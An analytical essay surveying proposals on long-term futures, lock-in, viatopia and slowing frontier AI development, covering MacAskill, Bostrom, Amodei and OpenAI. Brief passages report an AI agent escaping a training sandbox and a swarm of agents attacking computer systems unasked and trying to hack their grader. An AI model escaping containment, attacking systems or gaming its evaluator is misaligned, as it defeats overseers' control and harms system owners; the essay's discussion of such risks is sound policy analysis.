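### A utopia with a hidden flaw

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a hundred billion people who are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. They call this "common-sense utopia" and then look for mistakes that its inhabitants might never notice.

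Many of the minds in such a world might be digital. If people own them as they own software today, the minds may have much worse lives than they could have had, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If people give them votes instead, the minds could multiply until they outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way.

Wellbeing raises a similar problem. Today, money, health and education improve people's lives on almost any theory of what makes a life good. A society that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. It could create beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends, or beings who achieve and understand a great deal but feel much less pleasure. Supporters of either theory would think the other choice wasted most of the value that was possible. People would also have to decide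 how many beings should exist, how long they should live and who should own other star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such decisions often have no safe option that would be acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

They point out that serious moral flaws have been normal. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong.

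To explain how one flaw could ruin a future, they treat its value as a product. Each of several independent matters, such as the treatment of digital minds, gets a score from 0 to 1, and the scores are then multiplied. Five matters that each reach half their best give

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32

or about 3 per cent, although the average score is 50 per cent. A single failure can have the same effect. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If five scores are random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, a future that beats three quarters of the others is worth just 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about one in 65 is even half as good as that.

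Multiplying the scores makes some sense, because someone who has good friends, money and interesting work but also severe depression may have a life much closer to an ordinary one than to the best. However, the scores are probably not independent, since a society that thought carefully about digital minds would probably think carefully about other things too. If all five scores were equal, the average future would be worth about 17 per cent of the maximum, and about 13 per cent of futures would be worth more than half. If averaging the scores is right instead, the typical future would be worth half the maximum. Nobody can measure which of these is right, so the model helps explain how the target could be narrow but gives little evidence that it is.

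### Does value keep growing with resources?

Most people would be satisfied with far less than the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "easygoing liberalism" to think that a future has most of what matters if people are rich and can live as they like. They admit that this view is intuitive and their own sounds odd. They measure value by gambles, so if common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They add that tossing the coin could still be wrong, because other people's lives would be at stake.

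How narrow the target is depends largely on whether value keeps growing as people use more resources. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to the best possible future, people would also have to put nearly all those resources to the best use, which might be far better than the next best. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally, but they think other kinds of mind might have experiences that really were that much better.

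This view has an unwelcome result of its own. It prefers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. People can avoid this by putting a ceiling on value. For example, suppose that g star systems full of happy people are worth 1 − 2^(−g), where 1 is the ceiling. The first system is then worth half of everything possible, and the second adds a quarter. This seems to make the target easy to hit, but people also need to decide how to count bad things. If they count these separately, on the same scale, the total is

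V = (1 − 2^(−g)) − (1 − 2^(−b))

where b is the number of star systems full of misery. There are about 10²² stars within reach. If people settled all of them and only one system was miserable, V would be about 1 − ½, so one part in 10²² would have destroyed half the value.

Subtracting the bad systems from the good ones before applying the ceiling avoids this, because one miserable system then makes almost no difference. But then a civilisation with a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would be worth nothing, and adding one more pleasant star system would raise it to half the maximum possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make eutopia easy to reach.

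It is hard to know how much weight to give this conclusion, because every formula they examine implies something that hardly anyone would accept. Readers could reasonably trust their intuition about common-sense utopia more than any of the formulas. Life also need not be bad in a future that misses most of the possible value. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wildly better than today's world, and that all its joy and freedom would be real.

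### Coming to agree

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two ways humanity might deliberately reach a very good future. Most people could come to agree on what is good, or groups that disagree could trade.

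For the first to work, most people with power would have to reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any end. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to choose between ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set off from the same place in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

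Past moral progress is some reason for hope, but much of it happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot protest or strike, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since the very rich gain little from buying more, but so far there is little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

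Moorhouse and MacAskill see a difficulty with relying on AI advisers to settle the matter, whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, an AI might find it, but it could be so alien that people would not want to act on it. If there isn't, people who begin with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who thought that only pleasure mattered would have to agree on which experiences were best, out of a vast range that nobody has had yet.

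This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best future, though they might still agree on many futures to avoid.

### Moral trade and threats

Trade requires much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could work even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, reached the right view and wanted to act on it. A millionaire who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a small part of the world's wealth, because other people care about them less. People can make similar trades for moral reasons. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, he can start recycling in return for her no longer littering, and both will think the world is better. Similarly, people content with common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who thought bigger was always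 better, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Trade between groups works only if they want different things. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, have little to offer each other. Power must also be spread widely enough for people with the right view to have something to trade, and a majority must not ban what a minority values most. Each side must also trust the other to keep its promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help by making contracts that nobody can break.

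The most serious danger is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if he had never met her. Even rare threats could do great damage. If a unit of suffering is a hundred times as bad as a unit of happiness is good, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would cancel all the good done with the other 99. There is little public research on how to prevent this, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that stopped threats.

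After weighing these arguments, MacAskill expects the future to achieve about 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value if humanity survives. In his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, he had put this below 1 per cent. Since a few new arguments raised his estimate at least fivefold, it could easily change again.

### How early choices could last

Moral mistakes matter less if later generations can correct them, as they often have in the past. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this may soon change. He is concerned with lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to alter. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

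The mechanism he describes in most detail is a constitution that AI enforces. Rulers could set it up as follows:

1. They train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it its goal.
2. They put it in charge of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
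4. They reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals. It would be as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

The third step is easy, since an AI is a file and anyone who has the file can copy it. The first is much less certain, because companies cannot yet reliably give AI systems the values they intend. The original AI would also have to judge situations that the constitution's writers never imagined, and it might judge them badly. Bad judgments would make the constitution worse without necessarily making it easier to remove.

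Concentrating power requires less new technology. Rulers have long been able to destroy an idea permanently. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and their faith had died out across Europe by 1350. Rulers have found it much harder to keep their own power, because they faced rebellions and foreign rivals, and eventually died. AI could remove the threat of rebellion if robots replaced soldiers, and the threat from foreign rivals if one country's small lead in AI grew into military dominance. A concentration of power seems the most likely route to lock-in, since many governments would take the opportunity if they had it.

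Death is a harder obstacle to remove. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Nobody can do this today, but an AI trained to imitate a ruler might be good enough, or medicine might greatly extend human lives. People might also learn to alter their own minds, and a religious zealot could then make himself unable to doubt. This is even more speculative, and it would affect the long run only if such people held power for a very long time.

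Rulers could also design their successors. AI companies already try, crudely, to choose the values of the systems they build. If most future minds are artificial, each generation could pass its morality on to the next, and a dictator could create a population that didn't want to rebel, making secret police unnecessary. MacAskill worries that values could become fixed in this way even without a dictator. If moral progress depends on young people seeing things afresh, it might stop once parents and companies could choose what the young believe.

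The last two mechanisms would protect whoever was already in charge. One is technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered nearly everything they ever will, so no new invention can upset the existing order. Nobody knows how far away this is. The other is a lasting advantage for defenders in war. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found better weapons, but MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. This is largely guesswork, because there has never been a war between star systems.

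A government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and then forty, so it would not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It makes the less certain technologies more important, because a government only has to survive until the next technology arrives.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls three of MacAskill's claims in *What We Owe The Future* contentious: that society is fairly easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from flexibility to rigidity. The third is the least secure, since the most rigid regimes of the past have usually fallen. MacAskill replies that they lacked the technology to last, which is plausible but cannot be tested in advance. He is not confident that lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to remove about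 a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, so even on his view much would remain open in 2100.

### Too little steering or too much

The tools that could make a mistake permanent could also stop competition from determining every outcome. Suppose that in 2035 the leading powers agree on minimum standards for the treatment of digital minds. If nobody enforces the agreement, the country that treats them worst may get the cheapest labour, and others will have to copy it or fall behind. If AI systems enforce it forever, no country can cheat, but nobody can fix the agreement if the negotiators were wrong about which minds can suffer. The unbreakable contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill want for moral trade have the same drawback.

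One compromise is to make rules hard to break but possible to amend. The US constitution has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries, and Americans have been able to change it. But it originally protected slavery, and Americans ratified the amendment abolishing slavery only after a civil war. If AI had enforced the original text, opponents of slavery might have had no way to win.

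### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a halfway point he calls viatopia, a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future but has not settled what that future is. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. A viatopian society would be rich, safe from catastrophe and good at avoiding war. It would also keep many possible futures open, encourage people to think about their values, and let better arguments win over time.

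MacAskill contrasts this with utopian planning, in which people decide on an ideal society and then try to build it. Past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and he expects the same of any that people design now. The other alternative is what the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much merit in this but thinks it will not be enough when AI causes many huge problems at once. People will then need some way to decide, for instance, whether to hurry towards new cures or first improve their ability to coordinate.

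It is not obvious how different viatopia is from piecemeal repair. Simon, a commenter on a forum copy of the essay *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*, asked for examples where the two would recommend different actions. One may be a company claiming distant star systems. A piecemeal reformer has little reason to stop the company, because nobody living is harmed, while someone aiming for viatopia would object that the claim might permanently close off other futures. In the discussion with Moorhouse, another commenter suggested improving society step by step, since even the *Better Futures* essays imply that society will probably miss the very best outcome. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would usually recommend similar things, such as preventing a concentration of power. The commenter replied that a small improvement can sometimes lead away from the best outcome.

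Simon also proposed leaving the future to markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harmful activities. Another commenter objected that economic theory does not promise a good result. A market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, while one person lives splendidly and eight billion are miserable. Simon agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments may have less reason to do so once they no longer depend on people's work.

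### Who would agree to wait?

An older proposal for viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Ord have promoted. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to work out what it really wants, and only then make bold, irreversible changes. Proposed lengths for the second stage range from centuries to millions of years.

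Hanson attacked the idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that most irreversible change builds up from many small choices that are too hard to undo a few decades later, rather than from a few big decisions. Preventing it for centuries would therefore require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also grow used to a world without change. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group that liked it could keep it going forever, causing the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent. Ord had suggested using as few binding international rules as possible, but these might not stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes.

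Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that people might have to make some of the biggest decisions before the reflection could begin. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on. MacAskill had spoken of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or about 500 generations. Stocker doubts that every generation would give up things it wanted for distant descendants. Any group that expected to gain by settling the galaxy first would be tempted to break the agreement to wait, and the more others expected this, the less reason they would have to keep it. Stocker thinks the best reply to these objections is that very powerful computers might finish the thinking in days, but people would still have to build the computers safely and decide to trust their answer.

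Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, is more hopeful. Arel argues that most people are content once they have enough, so a society made rich by AI could keep them very satisfied while holding back the most dangerous technologies. Arel also expects sympathy from the leaders of AI companies, many of whom signed principles in 2017 that called for planning advanced AI with great care. The argument about contentment seems stronger, since signing a statement requires no sacrifice from a company and Arel concedes that competition may be pushing companies away from such careful planning. But satisfied people may see little reason to reflect, and could settle for common-sense utopia without asking what they had missed.

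In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill himself proposes asking for much less at first. The leading country in AI could pause development for one month, then decide whether it needed another. It could also invite every country to a one-month convention on issues such as AI rights and property in space. If delegates needed longer, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. A little reflection might persuade leaders that they needed more, just as a regime can extend ten years in power to twenty.

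Agreeing to pause for a month is easier than agreeing to pause for 10,000 years. But if each monthly extension had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of twelve passing in a row would be about 28 per cent. The comparison with a regime also holds only in part, because a regime usually grows stronger as it entrenches itself, whereas a country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Each extension could therefore be harder to win than the one before.

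## Would slowing down give people more say?

A pause has a downside even if every country joins it. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure disease and old age, each month of waiting would mean around five million deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much danger people should accept to avoid those deaths. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

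### Launch or wait

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Suppose superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of people would then die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching lengthens the average life when

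(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is then

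t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is zero or less, people should launch immediately. The formula weighs the people who would die during another year's wait against the risk that another year of research would remove.

To discount future years at 3 per cent, Bostrom adds 0.03 to the first bracket. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these waits:

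| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3 per cent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | none | 29 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If people value future years as much as present ones, they should wait longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Discounting future years favours caution because most of the extra life is centuries away, while a disaster at launch would kill people now. But if a successful launch would make life much better as well as longer, discounting can favour haste because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

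Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At a rate of 1/40, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or about 200 million. The true figure is about 62 million, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. The best wait would therefore be longer in many of these cases under a more realistic model.

### Fast, then slow

Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn most in the first weeks and months after a sufficiently capable system exists, when they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching that capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely.

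In another version of the model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is and run tests as they improve it. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

The plan also assumes that developers can study a very powerful system without much danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The agent escaped during training, before anyone had decided to release it. If the danger starts that early, a pause just before release would come too late to prevent it.

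### What the sum leaves out

Bostrom says his paper does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. Someone who counts them, as Ord does in his model, would accept a much longer delay for a small improvement in safety. People alive today also care about more than their own health and lifespan. They may want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom allows for family ties but thinks they roughly cancel out, since people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake might hurry for their parents'.

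He notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. Killing 97 of every 100 people to give the other three 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement under the first calculation, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the average length of life can't be the only standard, even for people who ignore future generations.

The model's most important omission on the question of who has a say is that it gives time value only if that time makes AI safer. If voters spent a year deciding what they wanted from superintelligence while researchers made no progress on safety, the model would count that year as a loss.

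Bostrom's argument also gives people who want more time a reason to put medicine first. He calculates that if people became confident that ordinary research would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would by waiting ten years today. This would be an unusual kind of differential progress, in which better medicine gives people time to be careful about everything else.

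### Learning by doing and by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that does not know whether a new technology is good or harmful. People can learn about it by using it more widely or by waiting. Wider use is risky because they cannot undo it, and waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good.

Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good, in which case full use brings society 10 units of benefit, and a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case full use does 20 units of harm. Full use today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 unit on average. If waiting a year would reveal which it is, society could avoid the harmful technology or adopt the good one a year late, for 9 units instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 9, or 6.3 units on average. But a company that gets the full benefit and suffers only a tenth of the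 harm expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 6.4 units, from going ahead immediately, so it will not wait.

People may learn nothing by waiting if nobody is using the technology. Suppose they can discover the harm only by letting a tenth of the population use it for a year. A small release, followed by a full one if no harm appears, is worth 0.7 × 9.1 − 0.3 × 2, or about 5.8 units. This is much better than full use today and better than a permanent ban, which is worth zero.

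Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". At each point the regulator works out how far it would develop the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The company can always go more slowly. The regulator raises the cap as good news arrives and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

They assume that the company gains more from success or suffers less from failure than everyone else, so any caution it shows beyond the cap also benefits society. They prove that no tax or other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the company has learned privately and however much its interests differ from society's in this way. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. The cap is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A rule that also rewarded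 the company for getting closer to the cap could have the same guarantee, but the regulator would eventually do better by removing the reward, since the company might then choose to stop earlier.

This is a good argument against setting a permanent limit while people still know little, and against having no limit until they know everything. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out rival countries, and they assume a regulator that wants what society wants and can see how far the company has gone. Their result shows how such a regulator should set the pace, but not how the public could get one. They add that extra time could let people build institutions or safety tools to reduce the harm, and that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used.

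### Amodei's speed limit

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. By September 2026, he had come to believe that AI companies needed to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

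He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers could now greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, limits that companies in democracies would agree on with government help, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states.

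*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, argues that people need "to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development. He thinks that a pause is infeasible, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Instead he proposes five principles for legislation, which Lifland (2026) discusses in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

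- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. This would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
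- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

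A single delay affects institutions differently from a wait repeated at every generation of AI. Suppose new generations arrive two months apart. A single six-week delay gives a parliament more time before the next generation, but only two months for each one after that. A 60-day wait at every generation could double the interval to four months, if companies made no other progress during the wait. Manheim and MacAskill both worry about the rate of change, so a repeated wait addresses their concerns much better than a single delay.

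Companies would still make other progress. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, since research would continue during it. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and he thinks the estimate of 2 or 3 days is slightly too low.

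### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes that AI companies share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The paper also proposes that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before its systems pass each new threshold.

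Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, warn that even if AI is perfectly aligned, something far beyond people's understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Wiener had a similar worry about machines that act faster than their operators can follow. If Altman and Brockman are right, people would need to limit capability even after solving alignment, so OpenAI's proposal differs from plans that treat alignment as the only obstacle.

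OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always predicted the next word fragment correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and one that always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has long tested its models on private code excluded from their training. The logarithm of their perplexity, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

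Companies already track perplexity, and it falls fairly smoothly as models improve. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two strong objections. Each company uses its own code, so comparing scores between companies means little. Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training, before a company rewards a model for successful answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A cap on perplexity would not have limited that improvement. Kaplan warned that a cap could push companies to do more of the later training, which may be more dangerous.

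Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI has not put a number on it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the idea, since Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend limits that adjust to new knowledge. It is fairer as a criticism of the present version, because their regulator can see when a company crosses the limit, and OpenAI has not yet proposed anyone who could.

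Amodei's plan is stronger here. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check that a company was keeping a new model out of its research, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. The White House has since called for similar steps across the industry, in an accord with leading AI companies. This somewhat supports Amodei's view that one company's example can change what others do.

### Too short to matter?

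In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when he should stop. After the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control, and the company made no progress during each 14-day wait, the waits would add up to a delay of 84 days.

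Even this is probably generous, since companies keep improving their methods while they wait. Häggström knows that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt one until its competitors have to. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay it whether or not others do the same. He supports the position that a leading company should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which its advocates call SURA. Scott Alexander has argued against this position, and Mowshowitz has argued for it.

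Lifland is less dismissive. He calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and thinks it gives the company useful practice. But he believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so American rules alone can't provide enough time. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would want development to resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

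Much of this disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help greatly. If he is right, a law that added several months could help a lot, but if Häggström is right, only stopping would be enough. Even Amodei's own measures would provide less time than he hopes for. Lifland estimates that a 90-day wait would add less than half a year, unless the agency lengthened it considerably.

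### Too costly?

Others object that any delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei takes this seriously, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. During a four-week delay, about 4.8 million people would die, or 0.06 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI could have saved all of them, the delay would save more of today's people than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to reduce that chance by 7 or 8 points. This objection is therefore weak against the delays that companies have proposed, but serious against a pause lasting decades.

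Even without a waiting period, AI could not save everyone who would die during one. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach most of the world. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during the wait. Amodei's version would restrict only the use of a new model to build better ones, so a laboratory searching for a cancer drug could in principle use the new model from the first day.

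A second objection is that rival states would not wait. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, and he has welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it would not slow AI development. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they neared dangerous systems, both could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that the data centres were idle. He warns that a treaty without inspection could drive AI work into secret programmes or give countries a reason to accuse each other of cheating.

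Bostrom also lists ways that slowing down could reduce the public's influence. If governments exempted the military from a pause, AI work would move to places with less democratic oversight. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control that might outlast its purpose. If companies kept improving chips and methods during a ban on training, AI might leap ahead when the ban ended, leaving people with no experience of the stages in between. He thinks the least risky kind of delay is one in which a leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, since the delay ends when a competitor catches up. That also keeps the delay short, because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

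A third group worries that the leading companies would write rules to protect themselves. A company with billions in revenue can afford licensed tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small one can. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, and OpenAI says that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. The effect on competition depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly hold back the leading company. A ceiling on capability would let competitors catch up, though companies already at the ceiling might then have little reason to fear new competitors. Agreements between the companies are the most worrying, because firms that agree to limit a safety risk could also agree to limit competition. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need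 government support.

### What the public wants

Surveys in the United States have found little support for developing AI quickly. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

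Both polls surveyed only Americans, and both took place before AI began to speed up in 2026. The questions also make caution easy to choose, since respondents give up nothing by asking for proof of safety. Someone who told Gallup they would accept slower AI might change their mind if their daughter had an incurable disease. But the margins are large enough that the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain them entirely. They suggest the public would want at least the kind of delay Amodei proposes, and probably a longer one.

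These answers are clearer evidence that people want safety than that they want to decide together where AI should lead. Someone who wants AI delayed until it is safe may be happy for companies to choose what it does after that.

### Time for what?

So far, companies have used extra time almost entirely to make AI systems safer. After its September pause, OpenAI announced measures to contain its models, such as training them without live access to the internet. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. But his five principles cover risks, tests and dangerous capabilities, and none requires anyone to ask the public what it wants AI for. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't propose a way to decide.

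The same thing happened at Asilomar, where the scientists used their moratorium to write laboratory rules and left most questions about the purposes of genetic engineering for later. Safety was more urgent, and it is also easier to set a deadline for, because engineers can specify what a test must show before a pause ends. Nobody can specify a similar test for whether a country has thought enough about what to do with its wealth if most work disappears.

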